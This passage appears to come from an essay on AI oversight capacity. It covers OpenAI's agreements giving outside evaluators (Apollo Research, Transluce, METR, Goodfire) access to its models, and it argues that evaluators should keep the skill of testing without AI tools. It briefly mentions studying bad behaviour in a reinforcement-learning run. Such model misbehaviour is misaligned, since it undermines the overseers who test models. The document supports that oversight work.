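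OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. Apollo Research will send six people for four months, and Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks. METR will study bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but argues that their access falls well short of what OpenAI promised. Even a few weeks with unreleased models is valuable for the evaluators' skills, because they learn about new systems before other outsiders can. But what they learn may be out of date within a year unless the visits continue.

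All these bodies try to recruit capable people, and some share tools and guidance. None appears to have published a rule on how recently its evaluators must have run a test without AI, or results showing whether they can still run one. Chen and colleagues write about helping newcomers learn the work and warn that the tools evaluators use to read agents' records also need evaluation. Checking those tools will require people who can read the records without them.

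National institutes could start measuring how well their staff can test models now, long before any treaty. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, imagines an international AI agency growing out of the network of institutes. Such an agency would probably draw many of its first inspectors from the institutes. If those people had done a few unaided evaluations each year, the agency would have a record of their earlier skill.
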